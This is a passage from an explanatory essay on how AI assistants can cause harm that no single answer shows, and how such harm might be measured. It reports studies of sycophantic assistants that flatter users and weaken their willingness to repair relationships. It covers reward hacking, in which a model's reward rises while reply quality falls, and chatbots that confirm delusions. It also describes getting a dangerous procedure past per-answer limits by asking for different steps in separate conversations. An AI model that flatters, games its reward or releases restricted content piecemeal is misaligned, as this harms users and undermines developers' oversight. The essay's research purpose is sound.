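The expected number of errors is the same, but the variance is n times as large. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products have 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Suppose one in a thousand of them asks about a new tax deadline, and p is 1%.

| | Independent sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
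| Expected number misled | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 109 | About 119,000 |
| What happens | Close to 12,000 people are wrong | 99% chance that nobody is wrong, 1% chance that everyone is |

Real assistants fall in between, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance is np(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The bracketed factor is the same one that makes surveys of whole regions less informative. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation in the example is about 12,000, as large as the expected number.

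Per-response evaluation estimates p, which is 1% in both columns, so it can't distinguish them. Whether the shared source is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of people misled at once. If each late tax return leads only to a €50 fine, the expected cost is the same. But a tax office can handle 12,000 late returns more easily than 1.2 million, and friends who asked the same assistant can't correct each other. With medicines or investments, many people suddenly making the same choice could itself do damage.

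A shared source also has an advantage, because its errors are easier to notice and a company can correct them for everyone at once, whereas nobody can track down 12,000 unrelated mistakes. This advantage is largest for factual questions with a public answer and much smaller for slightly bad advice about a marriage, which may never be noticed.

### Answers that shape the next question

A user's next question depends partly on the answer she has just read, although the case for pull treats her questions as given. For example, a user asks why she is always tired, and the answer mentions thyroid disease among six possible causes. She then asks about thyroid tests. She chose that topic, but she might not have thought of it without the answer.

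A small increase in the chance that users stay on a subject can greatly increase the time they spend on it. If the user's next question stays on the subject with the same probability q after each exchange, the average run lasts 1/(1 − q) exchanges, which is 5 at q = 0.8 and 10 at q = 0.9. An assistant that ended its answers about loneliness with a slightly more inviting question might therefore double the time people spend on the subject, even though they typed every message themselves. A reviewer who read only one of those answers might think it kind and miss this effect.

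Developers therefore can't treat the mix of questions in their logs as a neutral record of what people want, because earlier answers have influenced it. Conversations don't have to spiral, though. In the YouTube experiments, the difference between what people watched and what the recommendations offered barely changed as the session went on. An assistant can also lower q, for instance by suggesting that the user call a friend.

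### Where assistants now push

Assistants also increasingly contact people who haven't asked them anything. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Pulse, which sent ChatGPT users personalized updates. An OpenAI executive said it would help people "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask", according to Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* described a move "from answering questions to a proactive assistant". Pulse no longer exists, but other features have replaced it.

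| Feature | What starts it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | The assistant | Closed |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | An instruction the user gave earlier | Live, including for free users |
| ChatGPT dots | The user or the assistant | Live on Plus and higher plans |
| Text messages from dots | The user or the assistant | In beta for US Pro users |
| Gemini Daily Brief | The assistant, once a day | Live, and free in the US |
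| AI summaries above Google's search results | A search | Live |

Scheduled tasks replaced Pulse in the summer, according to IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT推出全新定时任务功能，今日起逐步推送* (2026). They mix push and pull, because the user chooses what ChatGPT should watch for and ChatGPT decides whether a change is worth a notification. ChatGPT may pause a task if the user hasn't interacted with it for a long time, which few feeds would do. Free users can have three active tasks, each running at most once a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

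Dots go further: they keep working after the user closes the chat and can suggest or complete next steps, as *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported at their launch in September. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that they can look through a user's connected apps between conversations. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as noticing that an internet bill has gone up or that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper. Since October some dots have also texted users updates that "may be relevant", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

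Google introduced its Daily Brief in May and made it free in the United States in September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). It gives users a daily list of their tasks and other important information (Gangwar, 2026, *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users*). Google's AI summaries are a less obvious case because the user does ask for something, but she asks for web pages and Google puts its own answer above them.

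AI can also supply an ordinary feed. Meta's Vibes applies TikTok's format to AI-generated videos. *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (Dorn, 2025) reviewed it soon after its launch. The distinction between assistants and feeds doesn't help in this case.

A reminder about a bill is very different from an endless stream of videos, and most people would probably welcome it. But any service that messages users unprompted has to choose what to include. If a user's email, calendar and past chats contain forty things it could mention and the brief has room for five, the service has to rank them. A company could rank them by how useful they are or by how likely the user is to tap on them, and all five could be accurate either way.

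OpenAI said that Pulse would learn from users' feedback and that its topics would pass safety checks to keep out harmful content. Such checks wouldn't detect that a lonely user had received a gentle suggestion about loneliness every morning for two months.

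## Which lessons from feeds apply to judging AI answers, and where does the comparison fail?

The worry that harmless messages could add up to harm comes from the study of feeds. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the fullest recent case for applying it to AI assistants. They argue that AI safety work suffers from "trajectory neglect", underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because it focuses on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

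They give three reasons why people might miss such harms. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to others, but someone who slowly loses confidence in their own judgement has nothing like that to show. The cause is also hard to establish, since someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant may be using it because they are isolated. And a test of outputs has a clear target, whereas researchers studying users have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline.

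This position paper has no new data and rests mainly on a point of logic. Testers who find no unacceptable answer in a sample have learned something about answers but not about the effects of months of use. That seems right, but it is less clear that the field neglects the problem, because Li and colleagues don't measure how much safety work already deals with long-term use.

### From a feed to a conversation

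Li and colleagues divide what feeds and assistants do into five steps. We can compare the steps by imagining a woman who has stopped speaking to her sister after a quarrel. She lingers on posts about selfish relatives, and every Sunday she asks an assistant whether she was right.

| Step | Her feed | Her assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | She pauses on posts about family rifts | She describes the quarrel and explains which advice she disliked |
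| Inference | She will probably watch more of these posts | She feels guilty and wants to hear that she was right |
| Personalization | Such posts move up her feed | The next answer uses wording that suits her |
| Influence | Strangers' stories make cutting off a relative seem normal | A reply about her own case makes her version seem settled |
| Updating | Her new pauses and likes adjust the ranking | She returns with more details, which the assistant may store |

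Li and colleagues suspect this loop is tighter in a conversation. An assistant can write a new argument instead of choosing among existing posts, and the user tells it in words what she wants. If memory is on, details carry over between sessions. The same assistant may help her with work and shopping, so something she said about her sister could affect its advice on another subject.

They call this a hypothesis about design and describe the whole comparison as "mechanisms to investigate". *Affective AI Safety* (2026) goes further and treats systems that hold a continuing conversation as different in kind from those that only infer or evoke emotions, partly because people give more weight to validation that seems to come from a social being.

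### Many acceptable answers

A limit on how bad each post can be doesn't limit how many bad posts a person sees, and the same is true of AI answers. But the number of bad answers matters only if each conversation has a lasting effect.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of a single conversation. In the study, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people with the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right than people with the other version did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

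Suppose each Sunday's conversation has that effect on the woman, and a fraction f of the accumulated effect is left a week later. After n Sundays, her willingness to make peace has fallen by:

0.49 × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

| Effect left after a week | Fall after 1 Sunday | Fall after 12 Sundays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Half | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Four-fifths | 0.49 | 2.28 |

A test of one conversation gives the same result in every row. Cheng and colleagues questioned people right after the chat, so their results don't show which row is closest to the truth.

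The best evidence on repeated use comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about situations where affirmation could be harmful, such as ending a friendship.

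Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming assistant became more inclined to take personal problems to it rather than to friends and family. The gap between the assistant and friends and family shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People with the affirming assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 points against 5.70 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no difference in time spent with other people, intellectual humility or emotional well-being.

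These effects are small and only weakly support the idea of accumulation. The shift in where people wanted to get advice appeared early and persisted, which looks more like the table's first row than its last. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood by the assistant grew. However, the researchers' assistants started afresh each time, while a commercial assistant with memory can build on earlier conversations.

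A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, found no significant effects from the types of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

The affirming answers in these experiments also might not all pass review, since a rater who looks for sycophancy can mark them down. But Cheng and colleagues point out that personal questions have no correct answer, which makes a single supportive reply hard to fault. A rater who reads one of the woman's Sunday chats sees only her side of the quarrel and doesn't know that she has asked eleven times before.

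### Whom an average leaves out

An average can hide serious harm to a minority if some people or subjects differ from the rest. Sycophancy clearly varies by subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automated grader to check about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

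So far, though, the evidence suggests that sycophancy doesn't affect some kinds of people much more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were larger for people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues found that accounting for personality and attitudes to AI made almost no difference. If sycophancy shifts nearly everyone a little, an average is a good way to detect it.

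But these trials could easily miss a small, badly affected group. The three-week study had about 340 people in each arm, so a group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute three or four people to each. People in a crisis may also be less likely to sign up for a paid online study. The Dutch research on teenagers found differences between individuals by questioning each one dozens of times, which few studies of assistants have done.

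### A score in place of the goal

Engagement is easy to count, but *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that it leaves out users' long-term health and the welfare of people who don't use the platform. DW Innovation applies the same reasoning to AI, warning that a system rewarded for soothing people will become less honest. The lesson applies only if the score diverges from the goal and a company optimizes for the score hard enough for the difference to matter.

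User approval can meet both conditions. In Cheng and colleagues' study, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the assistant again, even though those answers left them less willing to make peace. Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try the three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that a large company can optimize too heavily for user approval.

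A company could instead reward outcomes, such as whether the woman and her sister are speaking again. But she may have good reason to stay away from her sister, so reconciliation would also be an imperfect score. Measuring it would take months, while a user can give a thumbs-up in seconds.

### Between answering and refusing

Platforms introduced demotion because both deleting a borderline post and leaving it alone seemed wrong. AI companies have similarly added an option between complying fully with a request and refusing it. Developers traditionally trained ChatGPT's models to do one or the other, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that this works badly when the intent is unclear.

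OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who could be planning a celebration or building explosives. With GPT-5, OpenAI began training models on whether the answer is safe rather than on a guess about the user's intent. Training rewards the model for being as helpful as the safety rules allow, so it can explain the general principle and leave out details that would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 reasoning model was safer on such requests than the older o3, had less severe failures, and was much more helpful overall.

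Companies also use graded measures outside the answer. When OpenAI detects problematic content, it may warn the user, block the reply, prevent the user from sharing the chat or, rarely, ban the account. The UChicago Data Science Institute describes a study that recommends warnings over blocks where possible, because strict filters also stop legitimate work.

Partial answers make mistakes less serious in both directions, because an honest user still gets something useful and a dishonest one doesn't get everything. But the company now has to draw two lines instead of one, between full and partial answers and between partial answers and refusals. Users still have a reason to test both lines to get the rest of the answer, just as people posting on social media tested the limits to gain an audience.

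A limit on each answer also doesn't limit how much someone can learn from many answers. Suppose a dangerous procedure has ten steps and the assistant never gives more than three in one conversation. Someone who asks about different steps each time can collect all ten in four conversations. To prevent this, the company would have to connect the requests, which is harder if they come from several accounts.

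For the woman with the quarrel, the middle response is to sympathise and add that the assistant has heard only one side, which is probably the best single answer. But by the twelfth Sunday she may have learned to skip the caveat, and the same balanced reply then just reassures her. Li and colleagues suggest inviting other explanations when someone keeps asking for confirmation, but they don't want assistants to become confrontational whenever a conversation is repetitive. They note that seeing opposing views on social media doesn't always help.

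### Who holds the records

Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking came from a leak. AI companies hold similar evidence about their users. Anthropic's study of personal guidance shows that this evidence can be useful, but that much depends on the company's choices.

Anthropic began with a million conversations and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. Keeping one per user makes sense for estimating how common sycophancy is, because heavy users would otherwise count many times. But the woman's twelve Sunday conversations would appear as one at most. Anthropic also acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance.

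This lesson applies fully to what happens to real users over time, but only partly to what an assistant writes, because outsiders can test a chatbot themselves.

### An assistant writes what it shows

A feed can show the woman only what other people have posted, while an assistant can write a reply that fits her quarrel exactly. Tech Policy Press notes that developers can therefore build moderation into the model instead of only filtering its output.

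Whether this makes system-level harm more likely seems to depend on the subject. Some evidence suggests that assistants moderate people's political views. The writer Dan Williams, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), calls language models a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media took it away. Burn-Murdoch tested this idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published by the Financial Times in March 2026. He had chatbots discuss 61 political topics with simulated users, and found that every chatbot nudged them away from the most extreme positions. According to Hvylya, this held on average even when the chatbots knew a user's politics.

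UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" and disputed its premise that social media is inherently polarising. Using simulated users is a serious weakness, since they can show which way a chatbot argues but not whether it would persuade a person. On a related question, the UK AI Security Institute studied real people and found, somewhat reassuringly, that those who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine.

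None of this helps much with the quarrel. A chatbot can draw someone towards expert opinion on vaccines, but there is no expert opinion about the woman's sister. The assistant has only her account to go on, and can tailor its reply to it. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) sets the Financial Times article beside reports of "AI psychosis", in which conversations seem to reinforce delusions. A chatbot could be moderate on taxation and still agree too readily with users about their private lives. On personal matters, then, an assistant that writes answers is probably more likely to cause harm than a feed that selects posts.

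Some influences can also be harder to see when an assistant writes the answer. An advertisement in a feed is a separate post that the platform can label. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* warns that if companies placed advertising inside conversations, users would struggle to tell whether a chatbot recommended a product on its merits or for a fee. OpenAI says it keeps ads out of ChatGPT's answers, so for now the risk depends on whether the company keeps its promise.

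### No crowd of authors

Political parties in Poland and Spain told Facebook that they had changed what they wrote to suit its ranking. An assistant has no comparable crowd of writers competing for the rewards it gives. Website owners have some reason to write pages that assistants will quote, but nobody gains followers by getting an assistant to tell the woman that she was right.

This makes one important kind of system-level harm less likely. It also makes experiments more informative, because interference between users is weaker. Giving one person a less sycophantic assistant doesn't change the answers other people get, although it may change how she treats her sister.

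Users do adapt, however. In Anthropic's data, people pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, versus an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Someone who learns that complaining produces a kinder answer has a reason to complain again. But that answer reaches only that user, whereas a political party's harsher posts reach everyone who follows it.

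### Conversations nobody else reads

When someone posts about a family quarrel, a cousin can reply that it didn't happen that way, but in a private chat with an assistant, nobody else is there to object. Li and colleagues add that a stranger can inspect a public post, while usually only the user and the provider can see a tailored exchange, and even the user may not see what the assistant has stored about her.

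Privacy mostly makes harm harder for outsiders to see. It may also make harm slightly more likely, because other people aren't there to object to a one-sided story, and their objections can correct it. But privacy also helps, because a person who is ashamed to tell a friend about a problem may tell an assistant. Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness, at least for a short time.

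Saved chats record more than most feeds do, but someone would have to read them. Li and colleagues warn that monitoring people for harmful patterns can require access to sensitive histories and could become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting little data, keeping it briefly and getting consent. Those limits would also make slow changes harder to detect, so providers can't fully protect privacy and fully monitor for harm at the same time.

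### One company behind every answer

The people who write posts, the people who share them and the platform that ranks them are all partly responsible for a feed. An assistant's provider, by contrast, trains the model, sets its instructions and delivers the answers. In the United States, the provider probably can't rely on Section 230 for answers that its model composed.

This should make system-level harm less likely, because the company that can prevent the harm may also have to pay for it. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* calls sycophancy a design decision rather than an inherent property of chatbots, and warns that governments may repeat their failure to regulate social media. "Decision" is slightly too strong, since training can produce habits that nobody at the company chose, but a company does make a decision when it releases a model with a habit it knows about.

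The incentive is weaker when no single answer is at fault. The woman can't point to the sentence that estranged her from her sister, and a court would ask whether they'd have made up without the assistant. Li and colleagues propose letting users report a whole sequence of exchanges without identifying one offending sentence. A single provider's errors can also reach a great many users at once.

### A score on one answer changes all of them

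Deleting a post affects other posts only indirectly. It may discourage the post's author, and the moderator's decision may later help train a classifier. But when a developer uses an answer's score to train an assistant, the training changes the model that writes every later answer. Testing a finished model doesn't have this effect unless the company uses the results to choose which version to release.

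In a common training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same request. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its own reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and G is the number of answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Because the same model answers every request, it can also learn features that the higher-reward answers happened to share and use them when answering different requests.

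A slight preference can spread to many of an assistant's answers. Suppose 1% of the answers begin with "Okay", and a small bias in the reward raises the odds of that opening by 5% at every training step.

| Training steps | Answers that begin with "Okay" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 200 | 99% |

No rater would object to any one of these answers. The only problem is how often the opening appears, so it fits the definition of a system-level harm, though a trivial one.

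In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues report a very similar case. They trained a language model for 200 steps to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. A second model, trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, provided the reward. During training, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. When they used a different reward model to train a model to write stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

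The counselling replies also got worse, even as the reward kept rising. The score on a separate test of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. Replies declined most in how natural and unformulaic they sounded. So a score can replace the goal it was meant to measure, even when it comes from experts and has nothing to do with engagement.

Training also changed the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, even though the reward model scored only the answers. In the story-writing runs, the share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

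Scoring longer conversations did not solve the problem. In one version, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and was rewarded with their average score. The reward again rose while quality eventually fell. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new comparisons that marked down the bad habits. The counselling model then developed mostly different ones.

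Looking for patterns across many answers during training worked better. Every five steps, another language model read 32 replies and described any suspicious habit that recurred in replies to different patients. A judge then penalised each reply that showed it. With these penalties, the final test score was 3.80. The method can catch a habit only once it has begun to appear. Baldo and colleagues also tried it on one task at a time, whereas commercial assistants learn many tasks and combine several rewards.

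The same mechanism can spread improvements from one topic to another, which deleting individual posts from a feed can hardly do. Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships in which people pushed back. Claude Opus 4.7 then showed half its predecessor's sycophancy rate on relationships, and sycophancy also fell across other kinds of personal guidance. Many things change between versions, so Anthropic doesn't credit the new training with the whole improvement.

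If the woman gives a thumbs-up to the twelfth answer that reassures her, and the company trains on such ratings, the next version becomes slightly more likely to reassure other people about their own quarrels. Training on single answers therefore makes system-level harm more likely when the score has even a small bias, though it also lets a developer correct a fault for everyone at once.

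## How could an assistant be tested for harms that no single answer shows?

Suppose a developer samples 3,000 of an assistant's answers and reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them. The true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand. If each answer fails with probability p, the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

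(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this limit to OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, assuming each gets one answer a week of the kind the reviewers sampled.

| Clean answers in the sample | Highest likely failure rate | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.2 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,200 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. They depend on the sample resembling what people ask and on reviewers recognising every failure.

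Sampling more answers doesn't help testers find harm that lies in a sequence. A reviewer who read every answer the assistant wrote, one at a time, would still pass all twelve of the Sunday answers about the woman's sister. To find that harm, testers have to sample whole sequences of answers. The same limit applies to samples of sequences, and 3,000 clean sequences are far harder to collect than 3,000 clean answers.

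### Simulated users

The quickest way to get long trajectories is to have another AI model play the user. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people. Each simulated user talked to an assistant with memory over 60 sessions. In most runs, the user disclosed halfway through a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety. The researchers varied the user's tone, knowledge of health and path to recovery across 14,256 runs.

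Three mental health professionals helped define which advice suits which stage of recovery. A plan for long-term care is premature for someone who is still badly shaken and needs help to calm down. Another breathing exercise isn't enough once the person is ready to find a therapist. About 7.4% of the assistant's advice after a crisis was premature, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same conversations.

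The assistant did something clearly unhelpful in only 1.8% of sessions. But it often left out support the clinicians expected, most commonly by failing to follow up or help plan next steps. Even when users raised the crisis again, this happened in 67% of sessions for anxiety, 38% for self-harm and 31% for suicidal thoughts. A rater who reads one sensible, kind reply can't know that the assistant never asked about the crisis again.

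The 14,256 runs all derive from 22 people, so the sample is much smaller than it seems. The researchers also checked realism mostly one message at a time. Reviewers judged 88% of both real and simulated messages true to the person described. That is encouraging, but a simulated user could sound right in every message and still change over 60 sessions in a way no real person would. *MatrAIx* (2026), which describes a very large collection of simulated people, acknowledges that such simulations need stronger checks against long-term human data before anyone relies on them for safety.

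Shorter simulations make it easier to compare products. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges between nine chatbots and simulated users with vulnerabilities such as depression or psychosis. The chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, though xAI's Grok was an exception. The simulated users were told to provoke a failure, so these results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter one. The chatbots' behaviour may also have worsened partly because the simulated users pushed harder as the conversations went on.

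*DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests should draw on long, realistic conversations from vulnerable people, which general collections of chats don't cover. That would improve the simulations, though a simulated user still can't become lonelier or lose confidence in her own judgement. Researchers can use simulations to see how an assistant behaves over many sessions, but they have to study real people to learn how that behaviour affects them.

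### Counting in real conversations

Developers have records of real people's conversations and can search them with software. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over important personal decisions. The researchers saw statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the chats.

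A severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about two of these, and one sample in ten would contain none. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of them.

This method can find harm that builds up within a conversation. In most groups of conversations with a risk of distorted beliefs, the risk grew as the chat went on. The user suggested something, Claude agreed, and the user built on the agreement. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not connect the woman's twelve Sunday chats, each of which might show only a mild problem.

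The count of severe cases is also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. The software's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, from none to severe. A conversation that a person rated moderate and the software rated severe would therefore count as a match.

OpenAI has reported possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Among 1.2 billion users, 0.15% would be 1.8 million people a week.

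A weekly count doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. If the same people appear every week, 0.15% of users are affected over a year, which would suggest lasting dependence in a small group. If different people appear each week, the figure could reach 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), which would suggest many brief attachments. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by checking how many of the users it identifies in one month still show the signs three months later. It still wouldn't know whether ChatGPT had caused the attachment, because a count has no comparison group.

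### Trials lasting weeks

Randomised trials provide that comparison. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest early one, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, and reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. All nine of the resulting groups used a chatbot.

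In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who talked to ChatGPT by voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time. But the voice groups used ChatGPT for longer, 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for those who typed. Comparing only people with equal use undoes some of the randomisation, because people who talk for six minutes a day may differ from people who type for six. The updated version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, dependence or problematic use.

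Heavier use was linked to worse outcomes in both versions. But average use was only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for hours.

The three-week trial of affirming and neutral assistants by Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how well understood people felt. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points on average, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the affirming group. The reported drop in satisfaction with social life came from one of the study's exploratory measures, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

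The choice of comparison can decide whether a chatbot looks helpful. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a newer trial that assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. Without the journal group, a small improvement among chatbot users could have been mistaken for a benefit of the chatbot.

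A trial of a few weeks may be too short to detect the harms that cause most concern. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 first- and second-hand reports. Among the 64 that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. A four-week trial would have ended before most of these people reached the point the reports describe, though this doesn't show that the problems took a year to develop.

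Longer studies have so far mostly been observational. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year, according to 404 Media. Hedrih (2026) reports that lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for company, and that those who did tended to become lonelier later. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show which change came first. But a bereavement or a move to a new city could lead first to more chatbot use and then to more loneliness, even if the chatbot had no effect.

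Trials are also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if none of the 981 people in the four-week trial had developed a delusion, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3.7 million of 1.2 billion users.

### Keeping some users on the old model

A developer could run a much larger trial on its own service by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the older model for months after everyone else moves to the new one. OpenAI already tries new versions on a small share of users before release, so it would mainly need to continue that comparison after release.

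The main advantage is size. Suppose 0.15% of a new model's users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week, compared with 0.14% of the old model's users.

| Users in each group | Affected, new model | Affected, old model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 12 million | 18,000 | 16,800 |

With 1,000 users in each group, nobody could detect the difference. With 12 million in each group, or 1% of OpenAI's users, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 370 people between the groups.

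How long a test runs matters as well as its size. In a Facebook test, removing quality adjustments from the feed seemed to increase use after a month but had reduced it after two years.

A holdout compares one version with another, so it can't detect a fault that both share. If the old and new models both encourage the woman to avoid her sister, the two groups will look the same. To learn whether using an assistant at all makes people lonelier, researchers need a group that doesn't use one. Chat records also leave out most of a person's life, so the company would have to survey some users in both groups about their sleep, friendships and mood.

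The test also raises an ethical problem, because if the new model handles suicidal users better, the holdout group is worse off until the test ends. The company could apply urgent safety fixes to both groups and stop the test early if a clear difference emerged, but each shared fix would narrow what the test could measure.

### What users and outsiders can find

People outside the companies sometimes notice harms that nobody thought to test for. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used software to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and selected 575,000 that seemed to describe harms or fears about AI. One growing subject was grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. Testing the companion's answers could hardly have revealed this harm, because it came from losing the companion.

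These posts can't show how common AI harm is. Reddit's users are younger and more often male and American than the general population, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge. In a check of 50 posts that the software had selected, about 15 did not describe AI harm.

Users can also donate their chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations submitted by people who reported psychological harm. Conversations in which the chatbot used certain tactics were twice as long. Such records can show in detail how a conversation went wrong, but people whose conversations went well had no reason to submit theirs. The tactics might also result from long conversations rather than cause them.

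Both methods depend on someone realising something went wrong. In the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found that users had adopted distorted beliefs, most users still expressed those beliefs rather than regret, so they are unlikely to file a complaint.

Outside researchers can run their own tests, but a test account with no history may get different answers than one used for a year. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) makes this objection to most current audits. An auditor could build a realistic history over several months, or have volunteers ask the same questions from their own accounts. Approved researchers may eventually get data on ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it is unclear how far the Act applies to ordinary chat.

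### Privacy, speed and disagreement

A company would have to build a record of the woman's family quarrel to connect her Sunday chats, and a leak of that record could hurt her more than the advice did. Asking users to donate their chat histories avoids secret monitoring, but few people may be willing to share conversations about their health or marriage. Cha adds that asking users to explain what harms them makes them do extra work and give up privacy, and that this burden may fall most heavily on minorities.

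Another problem is that a trial of a particular product's safety may finish after the product is no longer available. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. By the end of September, OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra.

A trial of a behaviour's effect on people stays useful for longer than a trial of one particular model. If constant affirmation makes friends seem less understanding, that effect probably doesn't depend much on which model gives the affirmation. Researchers could establish the effect in a slow trial with people, then use quick simulations to check how often each new model behaves that way. The simulations would miss any harmful behaviour that no trial had yet studied, and a more persuasive model could have a larger effect than the one in the trial.

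Experts also disagree about what counts as harm. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning individual exchanges were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchanges correlated only weakly, at 0.41. The software's ratings correlated slightly better with a clinician's, at 0.49, so replacing the software with one expert wouldn't obviously improve the test.

If the disagreement is random error, averaging helps. The reliability of an average of k ratings is:

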